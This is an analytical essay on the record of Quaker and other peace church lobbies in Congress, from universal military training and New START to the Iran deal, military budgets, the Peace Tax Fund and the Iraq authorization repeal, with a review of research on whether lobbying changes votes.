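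Much larger groups also lobbied the same senators. America Magazine, a Catholic publication, reports that 30 bishops contacted senators during 2010, far more than on most bills, and that religious orders and ordinary Catholics sent hundreds of letters. The National Association of Evangelicals also supported the treaty, which gave conservative senators some religious cover that Quakers couldn't provide. Culp himself called Catholics "the most active and most important faith-based group" in the campaign. Lobbyists don't often credit other groups, so his statement is better evidence than anything FCNL later wrote about him. Two White House aides told the same reporter that they considered religious views in planning how to approach undecided senators.

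Military support probably mattered more. The treaty's backers included Robert Gates, the defense secretary, who was first appointed under Bush; James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Kevin Chilton, who commanded the nuclear forces (Common Dreams, 2010). As in 1963, senators could cite the military's support to justify their votes.

The administration also offered money. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had organized the defeat of the test ban treaty, wanted more spending on the warhead laboratories and factories. The Arms Control Association's *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* (2010) reports that officials met or talked with him or his staff at least 30 times. They eventually promised about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl still voted against the treaty, but the promise helped win other Republican votes. Quakers had worked for a treaty that came with a bigger budget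 for the warhead complex they wanted to shrink. The bargain included a new plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos, which the Obama administration postponed in 2012 and later abandoned. FCNL counts that among Culp's cancellations too.

The last problem was timing. Democrats had lost six Senate seats in the November election, so a delay into January would have meant finding several more Republican votes. On November 30, some Republican senators who had criticized the treaty for weeks spoke well of it, and the Council for a Livable World's *Prospects for New START by end of 2010 improve* (2010) suggested that day might be the turning point. The Senate consented on December 22 by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes, so seven of the 13 Republicans who supported it would have had to vote no for it to fail. FCNL alone is unlikely to have accounted for seven Republican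 votes, but it can more plausibly claim to have made a broad campaign more efficient.

### The Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran and six powers, including the United States, agreed to limit Iran's nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. Obama did not submit the agreement as a treaty, so he didn't need 67 senators, as he had for New START. A law passed in May gave Congress 60 days to pass a resolution of disapproval, which would have stopped him from lifting certain sanctions. He could veto the resolution, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, so 34 senators could save the agreement.

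FCNL had been preparing for years. Its leader, Joe Volk, went to Iran with a delegation of religious leaders in February 2007, when many people expected an American attack. In the Ploughshares Fund's *Faith-Based Organizations, Advocacy and The Iran Negotiations*, a 2014 interview, FCNL lobbyist Kate Gould said that staff and supporters had made hundreds of visits to congressional offices. They often took along people who weren't pacifists, such as Colin Powell's former chief of staff. FCNL had also recorded about 190 members of Congress who had publicly supported diplomacy with Iran, a much larger version of Culp's list.

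During the August 2015 recess, Gould helped set up more than 50 meetings between constituents and legislators, some of them through FCNL's first Advocacy Teams. Her campaign placed letters in newspapers in all 50 states, and 53 Christian leaders signed a letter to Congress. These details come from a CQ Roll Call profile by Rachel Oswald, which FCNL (2016) republished. People involved in the campaign described Gould to Oswald as a "critical player" behind the scenes. Joy Drucker, a former State Department official who was helping the White House find votes, said that few advocates could both organize local groups and bring their voices to Washington. Drucker was an ally, but she could compare Gould with other advocates.

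Many other groups lobbied on the Iran deal. Davis (2015), in *Lobbying Fight Over Iran Nuclear Deal Centers on Democrats*, described Obama telephoning undecided Democrats from his vacation house while a coalition met weekly at the Ploughshares Fund's office in Washington. The foundation said it had spent $11 million over six years to get an agreement. J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group, began a $5 million advertising campaign, and three dozen retired generals and admirals endorsed the deal. Against it, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee and its allies had more than $20 million for advertising. Davis didn't mention FCNL.

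By September, 42 senators supported the deal, eight more than Obama needed to sustain a veto. That was also one more than needed to block a vote on the resolution, so he never had to veto it. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, September 17* records two attempts to end the debate, which got 58 and 56 of the 60 votes needed. A third attempt also failed. FCNL (2016) said that supporters of diplomacy had won "against all odds".

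The Iran deal had a fair chance of surviving the Senate. All but four Senate Democrats backed a Democratic president on his most important foreign agreement, and no Republican did. Opponents needed 67 votes to kill the deal and never had more than 58. Lobbying made the most difference to the last few Democrats. Two more defections would have forced Obama to veto the resolution against the deal, which would have embarrassed him but left the deal in place. FCNL's earlier work may have mattered more. From 2006 to 2013 there was no agreement to defend, few groups were paying attention, and Congress kept considering bills that could have made negotiations harder. FCNL says it helped block some of them, though that is hard to check.

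### How presidents undid the agreements

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran deal without a vote in Congress. He could do this because Obama had avoided the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Iran kept to the main limits until 2019 and then gradually abandoned them. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by the next year the two countries were in the kind of war that FCNL had spent a decade trying to prevent. In November 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher 2026) described a "frozen war of rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz".

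A formal treaty would have been only a little safer. Trump also withdrew from two treaties that the Senate had approved, one on medium-range missiles in 2019 and one on observation flights in 2020. New START was set to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five. Trump's negotiators wouldn't extend it in 2020 without China. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it in February 2021, two weeks after Biden took office. FCNL (2025) cites its "faith-based pressure" for the extension as an example of what advocacy can achieve. But Biden had supported an extension as a candidate and needed no vote in Congress, so the 2020 election explains it much better.

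The earlier work still had some value despite the reversals. New START kept a ceiling on the two largest arsenals for 15 years, even though inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three years, which is little to show for a decade of work. But both agreements depended on who was president, and FCNL is set up to influence Congress. It could help win votes on the agreements, but Congress didn't vote when they ended.

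Weapons cancellations have lasted better, because a president who wants a weapon back has to ask Congress for money, but similar proposals do return. The first Trump administration put a low-yield warhead on submarines, and in 2023 the Pentagon announced a new version of an existing bomb for use against some "harder" targets. Congress now requires the government to be able to make 80 plutonium cores a year, and one of the two factories is under construction at Savannah River in South Carolina, where FCNL says Culp had helped to stop the Modern Pit Facility. Eighty cores a year is a fifth of the capacity officials once wanted, so the earlier opposition may have had some lasting effect. These later programs are also a good reason for a lobby to stay open, since one that closed after its victory in 2005 would have missed them.

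### After New START

The lobbies began asking for a successor to New START well before it expired. In 2024 FCNL led a letter from 17 interfaith organizations supporting arms control resolutions in both chambers. FCNL (2024) named six sponsors of the resolutions, all Democrats. New versions followed in 2025. The resolutions were nonbinding calls for negotiations, and Congress passed none of them before the treaty expired.

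In January 2026 more than 50 religious organizations signed a letter to Congress, which FCNL published. The signers included FCNL, AFSC, MCC, the Church of the Brethren's Washington office, the Episcopal Church, the Islamic Society of North America and seven branches of Pax Christi, a Catholic peace group. The National Association of Evangelicals did not sign, so the coalition was weaker than in 2010 among the churches that Republican senators listen to most. Sixteen organizations also got about 16,000 people to send more than 70,000 letters to Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* (2026). In a YouGov poll, 91 percent of registered voters wanted a deal with Russia that kept or lowered the limits. Large majorities had also wanted the test ban in 1999.

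Putin had offered to keep observing the limits while the two sides negotiated. Trump turned him down, and New START expired on February 5. A day later, senators wrote to Trump that no binding limits applied to the two countries' strategic weapons for the first time in more than five decades. They asked for an informal understanding to keep the old limits for the time being (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026). In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the paper that no talks were under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

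Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for the dialogue and said nothing about negotiating reductions. China has always refused three-way cuts on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball called the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient". The five largest nuclear powers had said the same thing about nuclear war in 2022, and had been holding such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. He wants them to freeze the size of their forces first and promise not to load extra warheads onto their existing missiles.

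Republicans lost control of Congress in the elections that month. The new majority can't make Trump negotiate, and any treaty he signed would still need Republican votes in the Senate. The majority could try to block funding for loading those extra warheads, but the bill would need his signature.

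## Military spending, war taxes and war powers

By May 2024, American military spending was higher after inflation than at any point in the Cold War, according to EconoFact's *U.S. Defense Spending in Historical and International Context* (2024). It has kept rising, and reducing it is the goal the peace church lobbies have failed at longest. Over the same decades, they were on the winning side of two long campaigns. In 1952 the House killed a plan to require military training for every young man, and in December 2025 Congress repealed the laws that had authorized two wars against Iraq.

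### Eighty years of military budgets

FCNL opened in the middle of the Second World War. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending* (2020) puts defense spending at more than 40 percent of the economy in 1943 and 1944. The table below gives spending since then in 2024 dollars, using figures from *U.S. Defense Spending*, a page on a private website. It pairs each figure with something that at least one of the three lobbies wanted around that time. The last row is the Trump administration's request for fiscal year 2027, in current dollars. According to *Inside the $1.5T Budget Request* (Hadley, Cox and Losey, 2026), it would be a 44 percent increase in one year.

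| Year | Military spending | What the lobbies wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | $1,400 billion | No peacetime conscription |
| 1948 | $115 billion | No universal military training |
| 1953 | $610 billion | Universal disarmament |
| 1968 | $725 billion | An end to the Vietnam War |
| 1979 | $490 billion | An end to making nuclear weapons |
| 1986 | $765 billion | A freeze on military spending |
| 2000 | $525 billion | Limits on arms sales to abusive governments |
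| 2010 | $990 billion | Withdrawal from Iraq and approval of New START |
| 2027 (request) | $1,500 billion | The Slash the Pentagon Budget Act |

The lobbies usually focused on a particular war, treaty or weapon rather than on total military spending. Only the freeze, which Delton Franz of the MCC office supported in 1984, and the current bill concern the total. Only one item on FCNL's list of milestones concerns the size of the Pentagon's budget. In 2016 FCNL helped block an $18 billion increase, roughly 3 percent of the budget, but this did not reduce existing spending.

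U.S. military spending has fallen several times, mostly because a war had ended. PolitiFact's *Defense spending and troop levels after major U.S. wars* calculates a drop of 92 percent after the Second World War and 26 percent after Vietnam. The Council on Foreign Relations says spending fell by a third in the 1990s, after the Cold War. It fell again in 2013, from $671 billion to $619 billion in 2011 dollars, as American operations in the Middle East shrank and automatic budget cuts took effect. Congress had adopted those cuts to reduce the deficit, and they worked by formula, so no member had to vote to close a particular factory or base.

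Comparisons over such a long period depend on which prices one uses to adjust for inflation. In the table, spending in 1968 is well above spending in 1953. A list from Brooklyn College puts 1953 higher, at $437 billion compared with $389 billion for 1968, both in 1996 dollars, and The Washington Times (2007) gives nearly equal figures for the two years. The same problem affects the newest request, for $1.5 trillion. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Hadley and colleagues that spending in 1945 came to a little under $1.2 trillion in today's dollars, so the request would easily be a record. By the website's figures, it would only about equal spending in 1945.

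Supporters of bigger budgets prefer to measure spending as a share of the economy. Military spending took 14.2 percent of national output in 1953 and about 4 percent in 2006. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts its recommendation at 3.22 percent, while calling it the largest annual investment of its kind in American history. The percentage is a good guide to what the country can afford, but pacifists object to the size of the military the money buys, which the percentage measures poorly.

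### Why the total is harder to cut than a weapon

Opponents of the bunker buster needed one subcommittee chairman to leave one item out of a bill. Nobody in Congress has that kind of power over military spending as a whole. Four committees work on it each year, two in each chamber. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reported in August that three of them had produced their own versions. Congress also funds military construction and family housing, as it does warheads, outside the main defense appropriations bill.

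For the past two years, the administration has also requested part of the military's money as one-time spending through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If a lobby won a cut in the annual bill, Congress could restore the money through reconciliation. Senate appropriators dislike this practice only because they want the money in the annual budget, where the Pentagon can count on it.

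Members of Congress also find it hard to vote against the annual defense policy bill. The White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025) lists a military pay raise in the latest one, along with weapons programs and construction. A member who thinks the bill authorizes too many missiles has to vote against the pay raise too. The House passed the final version 312 to 112, according to Shafaq News' *US Defense Act 2026* (2025).

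Jobs also make military spending hard to cut. The B-1 bomber alone brought money to 48 states. A representative can safely oppose a weapon built in other districts, but a cut across the whole budget would affect almost every district with a base or a supplier. Workers who might lose their jobs know it, and their employers can pay lobbyists, while people who might benefit from lower taxes or better schools usually don't know that a particular vote would help them.

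Some of the money is also committed years ahead. For 2027 the administration wants $43.4 billion to begin multiyear contracts for munitions. The Senate committee generally supports such contracts but warns that, if underfunded, they tie up "increasing shares of total budget authority." A new Congress can't easily cancel contracts that an earlier one approved, which is why contractors like them and why a peace lobby should worry about them.

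Cancelling a weapon doesn't necessarily reduce the total either, because appropriators often spend the money on another weapon. A war also gives them new reasons to spend. The Senate committee argued that American operations in 2026 had shown how thin the country's munitions stocks were. FCNL had spent much of that year trying to stop the largest of those operations, the war with Iran. The committee recommended $1.07 trillion for the defense bill, about $25 million, or 0.002 percent, less than the administration had requested.

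### The Peace Tax Fund

Some Quakers and Mennonites object less to the size of the military budget than to having to pay for it. American law has long excused conscientious objectors from fighting, but never from paying for weapons. Some have refused to pay all or part of their income tax and accepted the penalties. The Peace Tax Fund bill would give them a legal alternative.

Under the bill, taxpayers who oppose taking part in any war could certify that belief in writing. The bill uses the same test as the military draft law, so moral and ethical objections count as well as religious ones, but opposing one particular war isn't enough. Objectors would still pay their full income, gift or estate tax. The Treasury would put the money in a separate fund, which the government could spend on any nonmilitary purpose, and would report to Congress each year on how much the fund received and how the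 money was spent.

Ronald Dellums, a California Democrat, introduced the first version of the bill in 1972, and Mark Hatfield later sponsored it in the Senate. John Lewis, the civil rights leader and Georgia congressman, was its House sponsor until he died in July 2020. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an old friend of the MCC office, took over on July 19, 2021, the latest step recorded in the Peace Tax Fund's *About the Bill*. Congress has never passed the bill. Unfinished bills expire with each Congress, so supporters have to reintroduce it every two years.

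The usual objection is that the fund wouldn't reduce military spending, because Congress would still decide the size of the military budget. If 100,000 objectors each paid $10,000, the fund would receive $1 billion and might spend it on hospitals and parks. But the government already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on nonmilitary programs, so it could move $1 billion of other people's taxes from those programs to the Pentagon.

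This objection is strong if the aim is to reduce military spending, but weaker if the aim is to protect conscience. Exempting an objector from the draft doesn't shrink the army either, since the army can take someone else. Congress allows the exemption because it thinks nobody should have to kill against their conscience. People disagree about whether paying for a weapon is enough like using one to deserve the same treatment, and the draft exemption doesn't settle that question.

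Officials worry more that one such exemption would lead to others, since people who oppose abortion, immigration enforcement or foreign aid might ask for funds of their own. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to exempt an Amish employer from Social Security taxes, noting that someone who believes war is a sin could then make a similar claim against income tax. The bill's supporters can answer that their fund would excuse nobody from paying and might even bring in money from people who now refuse. But supporters of the other funds could give the same answer, so it doesn't resolve the worry.

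Pacifists have their own reason to hesitate about the bill. A Quaker who believes that her taxes no longer pay for war may lobby less against the military budget, even though the budget hasn't changed. Unlike the lobbies' two slow successes, the bill has also never had many supporters who weren't pacifists.

### Universal military training

Universal military training, or UMT, would have trained every able-bodied man at about 18 and then kept him in reserve for a future war, whereas the draft took some men for a full term of service. The version of UMT that reached the House in 1952 called for six months of training, followed by seven and a half years in the reserves or the National Guard.

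The prospects for universal military training (UMT) looked good. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky introduced a bill in January 1945. President Truman asked for UMT year after year, and Generals George Marshall and Dwight Eisenhower supported him. *Universal Military Training* (Vanhoy, 1967) collected polls from 1945 through 1947 in which 65 to 76 percent of Americans were in favor. Time's *To Train or Not to Train* reported that the American Legion and the Veterans of Foreign Wars testified for UMT.

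Many churches, teachers, labor unions, farm groups and the Socialist Party opposed universal military training (UMT). Religious groups said it would make the country militaristic, and educators didn't want to lose young men at the age when they started college or learned a trade. Others argued that atomic bombs had made mass armies obsolete. The newly independent Air Force, which wanted bombers, also opposed UMT proposals, so pacifists had an ally in the military.

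Much of the organizing went through the National Council Against Conscription, which held its first official meeting in Philadelphia in December 1945. It lobbied newspaper and magazine editors about their coverage, according to TriCollege Libraries, and its supporters included Albert Einstein and the novelist Pearl Buck. The council also made practical arguments that could appeal to congressmen who weren't pacifists. For example, one of its pamphlets quoted a military journal to show that UMT would waste money because the men would need retraining before they could fight.

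FCNL describes its part as an eight-year campaign. A former staff member recalls in Friends Journal that in 1947 and 1948 Quakers of all ages and from every part of the country came to Washington "to tramp around Capitol Hill" against the plan. By Eshleman's count, Mennonites testified or met officials about conscription in five of the eight years from 1945 to 1952.

Soon afterwards, in 1949, FCNL's director, E. Raymond Wilson, decided to oppose the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO. He and the same staff member wrote a 32-page pamphlet and printed a copy for every senator. Few Quakers came to FCNL's annual meeting that year, and those who did seemed unconvinced that they should make a major effort. The Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13. FCNL had the same leader and much the same methods as in the UMT fight, but it had few allies and its own members were lukewarm.

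Congress meanwhile kept putting UMT off. Three sets of hearings between 1945 and 1948 filled more than 2,300 pages but produced no law. The Harvard Crimson reported that one bill got stuck in the House Rules Committee, which was split six to six. In 1951 Congress approved UMT in principle but left the program itself to a second bill.

That bill came to the House floor in March 1952. Carl Vinson of Georgia, who was managing it for the administration, tried to save it by offering to delay the start of training until the draft ended and to let the program expire in 1958. Dewey Short, a Missouri Republican, pointed out that supporters had been saying for weeks that training must start at once. "If we never begin U.M.T., we will not have to end it," he said. The Harvard Crimson's *House Sends UMT Measure Back to Committee Stage* describes a confused afternoon in which members voted 150 to 145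 to substitute compulsory military training in schools, then reversed themselves and sent the bill back to committee by 236 to 162.

Time blamed the defeat on the Pentagon, which had weakened the plan so often that it no longer made sense, and on the Korean War, because the draft had already taken most of the young men UMT would have trained. Its report did not mention the Quakers. At least 37 members would have had to change their votes to save the bill, far more than FCNL could have swayed alone. The opponents' strongest claim to credit is for the earlier delay. In 1947 a determined president and about 70 percent of the public supported UMT, and each year of delay left more time for events to undermine it.

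Delay works much better against a new program than against an old one. While universal military training (UMT) was delayed, no camps opened and no towns came to depend on them. The military budget, by contrast, already supports millions of people, and Congress normally continues the old budget when it fails to agree on a new one. The burden of UMT would also have fallen on families with sons, who could see it coming. Even so, the victory was limited. The draft continued until 1973, and by 1955 the opponents were fighting a plan for larger reserves that they thought would lead back to UMT. The Harvard Crimson's *Pacifist Group Attacks Reserve Program Bill* mentions a months-long letter-writing campaign by the National Council Against Conscription and the Methodist Church.

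### Repealing the Iraq authorizations

Congress hasn't declared war since 1942. It now passes authorizations for the use of military force, laws that let a president fight a particular enemy. The 1991 authorization covered the Gulf War and the 2002 one the invasion of Iraq. Neither had an end date, so both remained law long after Saddam Hussein died, and later presidents sometimes cited them for other purposes.

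The House first voted to repeal the 2002 authorization in 2019, as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators removed the repeal. In January 2020 President Trump cited the 2002 law as his authority for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Iraq. That gave the repeal effort new urgency, and the House voted for repeal again in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The Senate voted for repeal in March 2023, but a new Congress had begun by then, so the earlier House votes no longer counted, as JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) explains.

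The repeal of the authorizations became law on December 18, 2025, when Trump signed the final defense bill, not in October, as FCNL's April 2026 report to Quakers says. The House passed a version of the bill with a repeal in September. On October 9 the Senate added the repeal to its own version through an amendment by Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. ASIL, a society of international lawyers, says the Senate adopted the amendment by 77 to 20. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) says the Senate adopted it by unanimous consent, so 77 to 20 was probably the vote on the whole bill.

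Roll Call describes the repeal as the first of a war authorization since 1971, when Congress withdrew the Gulf of Tonkin resolution on Vietnam. FCNL had worked on it for decades, but so had others, including some it rarely agrees with. The Heritage Foundation's *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars* says that the conservative think tank had supported repeal for more than five years. Concerned Veterans for America, a group that wants fewer foreign wars, also celebrated. Rep. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, said he had worked on the repeal during the final negotiations. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Issues Statement on NDAA* (2025), from the office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, gives the credit to Barbara Lee, a former Democratic congresswoman from California. Roll Call's history of the repeal doesn't mention any outside group.

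FCNL probably helped most in the years when the repeal kept failing, because someone had to find new sponsors in each Congress and persuade them that repealing an old law was worth the effort. Its Advocacy Teams are well suited to that work. The last step seems to have been easier. Trump had opposed repeal in his first term but made no public comment this time, and by 2025 no contractor or military operation depended on either law.

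The repeal, which FCNL had long sought, also benefited from the same legislation that makes military spending hard to cut. It became law as part of a bill that authorized roughly $900 billion, a military budget FCNL thought far too large. The repeal took up parts of two pages, 2902 and 2903, and members who wanted the bill's weapons and pay raise voted for it too. As separate bills, repeals had passed one chamber or the other but gone no further.

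### What the repeal changed

The repeal removed two laws that a president might have stretched to cover a new war. Loren Voss, a fellow at the national security law publication Lawfare, said members of both parties had worried about this, especially with the 2002 law. But presidents also claim a constitutional power to use force, and the 2001 authorization against those responsible for the September 11 attacks is still in effect. Task & Purpose's article *As Congress tries to claw back power*, published just before the final vote, argued that the repeal might therefore make no difference.

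Events soon supported that view. While Congress was considering the repeal, the Senate twice refused to limit American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific or possible strikes on Venezuela, and the House rejected two similar resolutions. Kaine thought that in a secret ballot the Senate would have voted 97 to 3 for the Venezuela resolution, "if people weren't afraid of alienating Donald Trump." On February 28, 2026, ten weeks after the repeal became law, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Trump did not need the Iraq authorizations to do so.

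Opponents of the Iran war have repeatedly forced votes on it under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law meant to let Congress end a war that it hasn't authorized. In June the Senate adopted a resolution that the House had already passed, the first on Iran to pass both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*. The war continued, and in July the House passed another resolution, but the Senate rejected a similar measure, according to Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). The Senate rejected another in September, 50 to 49.

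FCNL's lobbyists and Advocacy Teams worked on the war throughout this period. In September, FCNL's *This Week in the World* (2026) linked it to record fuel prices and hunger abroad as well as the killing of civilians, so its appeal didn't depend on pacifism. Republicans did badly in the midterm elections on November 3, largely because of the war. The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* reports that the next resolution failed by 51 votes to 48 on November 19, with only three Republican senators, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul, voting for it.

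Even if the measure had passed, it might not have stopped the fighting. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) identifies it as a concurrent resolution, which both chambers adopt without sending to the president. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, most lawyers have doubted that Congress can bind a president this way. A joint resolution would be binding, but Trump could veto it, and the November resolution fell 19 votes short of what a full Senate needs to override a veto.

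## Small lobbies compared with mass mobilization

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s brought close to a million people to one rally and produced no binding law. Twenty years later, Congress cancelled the bunker buster while a handful of organizations lobbied against it and hardly anyone marched. The small lobbies had the better result, but the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the lobbying or the marches.

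### What would have happened anyway

A lobby's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, and it is harder to estimate when the lobby has allies. Suppose a treaty needs 67 votes and gets 68, and that a Quaker lobby and a Catholic lobby each persuaded one senator. The treaty would still have passed if only one of the lobbies had been absent, so neither changed the result by itself, but together they did. If the treaty had received exactly 67 votes, losing either lobby's senator would have defeated it, and each lobby could truthfully have claimed full credit for its passage.

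The written record overrepresents successful lobbying. Lobbies describe their wins to donors, as FCNL does in its list of milestones. A bill that never gets a hearing leaves no roll call and few documents. Lobbyists also work on most of the efforts that fail, so their involvement in a victory doesn't show that they caused it.

Even legislators may not know what changed their minds. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* points out that lawmakers get information from staff, constituents, the media and each other, so it is very hard to tell whether any one piece of information affected a vote.

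David Culp's willingness to credit the Catholics on New START is better evidence than some other kinds. The margin of a vote is also useful, mostly for ruling claims out.

### Ninety-eight issues

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) chose issues to study without first looking for lobbying victories. They sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving those that lobbied most a better chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for about four years.

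Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on six in ten after four. When it did change, major revisions were more than twice as common as modest ones. Lobbying continued for at least six years on 62 of the issues, so FCNL's long campaigns are less unusual than they look.

Money was a poor predictor of lobbying success. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47 percent of the time. According to a synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. This sounds encouraging for citizens' groups, which spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying in the sample, compared with just over $1 million for businesses.

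This is limited evidence, partly because wealthy groups often faced wealthy opponents, as each side called for help when the other did. Companies also joined coalitions with charities, and all members of a coalition win or lose together. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance of resources. When the side seeking change had the advantage, policy changed on five of 12 issues (42 percent), hardly more than the rate for all 98 issues. When the defenders of existing policy had the advantage, policy changed on one of seven. Money may therefore be more useful for stopping change than for producing it, though 19 cases are too few to be sure. Existing policy may also reflect money spent decades earlier.

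Having allies in the middle ranks of government, such as subcommittee chairs and senior agency officials, correlated with success more consistently than money did, although the correlations were weak. About 40 percent of the advocates the team counted were officials rather than outside lobbyists. David Hobson, who chaired the subcommittee that stopped the bunker buster, was an advocate himself, and describing him only as someone lobbyists influenced would leave out most of what he did.

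Blocking a change in policy is easier than winning one, which also helps explain the peace churches' uneven record. Opponents of universal military training and the new warheads only had to stop proposals, while supporters of a test ban treaty or a smaller Pentagon budget need Congress to change existing policy. FCNL could have lobbied equally well on all four issues and still have done much better on the first two.

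### Trials on real legislators

Randomized trials come closer to showing what legislators would have done if no one had contacted them. Researchers have lobbyists or volunteers contact randomly chosen legislators, then compare those legislators with the rest.

Messages from the public have produced the most encouraging results. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post, summarizes two trials by Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University. In a New Hampshire trial published in 2009, some state legislators received about three e-mails each in favor of a bill, and their support for it was 20 percentage points higher than that of the other legislators. Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009) reproduced Bergan's conclusion, which called the effect "substantial".

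Bergan and a colleague later arranged phone calls to Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised support by about 12 points. Legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls, and those who received 65 seemed to respond slightly less, though the trial was too small to be sure. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, still thought researchers knew relatively little about advocacy campaigns and urged citizen groups to run more experiments.

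*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports four trials in two state legislatures in which lobbyists did worse. In the first, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well briefed members in person on bills to help veterans. Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he was supposed to discuss with them, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. In two other trials, a private college's lobbyist sent legislators a page of research on a budget item and asked them to tweet their support. Between 1 and 4 percent did so, with or without the research. In the fourth, a trade association president tried something similar, and no legislators tweeted.

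In the veterans' trial, a legislative staffer gave the same briefings to other members, who cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists. This may be true, but their evidence is thin, because the staffer happened to draw two popular bills unusually often. After the researchers adjusted for this, the effect fell to 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is small enough to be due to chance.

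These trials are fairly good evidence that a fact sheet from an interested party changes few minds. They are weaker evidence about lobbying as FCNL's Edward Snyder practiced it, because none could reproduce a relationship built with a senator over years. The trials also involved bills that were already written, and a lobbyist may have more influence over a bill's wording than over a legislator's opinion of the finished text.

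Camp and colleagues also describe two recent trials. Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's employee made no difference to state legislators, while calls from constituents may have helped. Grose and coauthors (2022) found that lobbying legislators' aides raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only if the lobbyist took the aide to dinner. On this limited evidence, FCNL is right to put so much effort into getting constituents to speak to legislators themselves.

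A small lobby may also have an advantage in recruiting volunteers. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes trials by the political scientist Hahrie Han with a health care group's 3,750 members. A standard e-mail got 3.7 percent of recipients to sign a pledge, while one that repeated a member's own earlier words got 11 percent. A personal phone call that referred to past participation and asked for advice raised attendance at an event from 1.4 to 11 percent. An organizer who has known her volunteers for years can remember what they said and did without a database. Magee runs an advocacy organization and has an interest in finding that advocacy works, but random assignment makes these results hard to dismiss.

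### From statehouses to Congress

A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people. Three e-mails from a district that size are equivalent, relative to population, to 760 from a congressional district, and the legislator receives far fewer messages overall. *Writing Your Representatives* cites 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a member of Congress in 2013. The bills in the trials were also easier to support than most arms control measures. Few state legislators risk their careers by helping veterans or opposing bullying, but a Republican senator who votes for a treaty may have to defend that vote in a primary.

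The forum post tries to adjust for the difference in scale and estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages, with a range from 810,000 to 17 million. By that estimate, the 70,000 letters that peace and arms control groups generated before New START expired might have had a 3 or 4 percent chance of changing a result, if Congress had held a vote. The calculation is rough because it rests on two state bills and assumes that an extra message always has the same effect, which the Michigan trial gives some reason to doubt.

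One trial did take place in Congress, but it measured access to officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. In 2013 CREDO e-mailed 191 House offices to request meetings for about a dozen of its members in each district, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The e-mails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called these members "local campaign donors", and the rest called them "local constituents".

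The supposed non-donors met the representative or the chief of staff in 2.4 percent of offices, and the donors in 12.5 percent. They got a meeting of any kind in 43 and 48 percent of offices, respectively. If FCNL's volunteers fare like CREDO's "constituents", most of their 841 visits in 2025 were with less senior staff. The trial can't show whether better access leads to better results, because only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and it never came to a vote.

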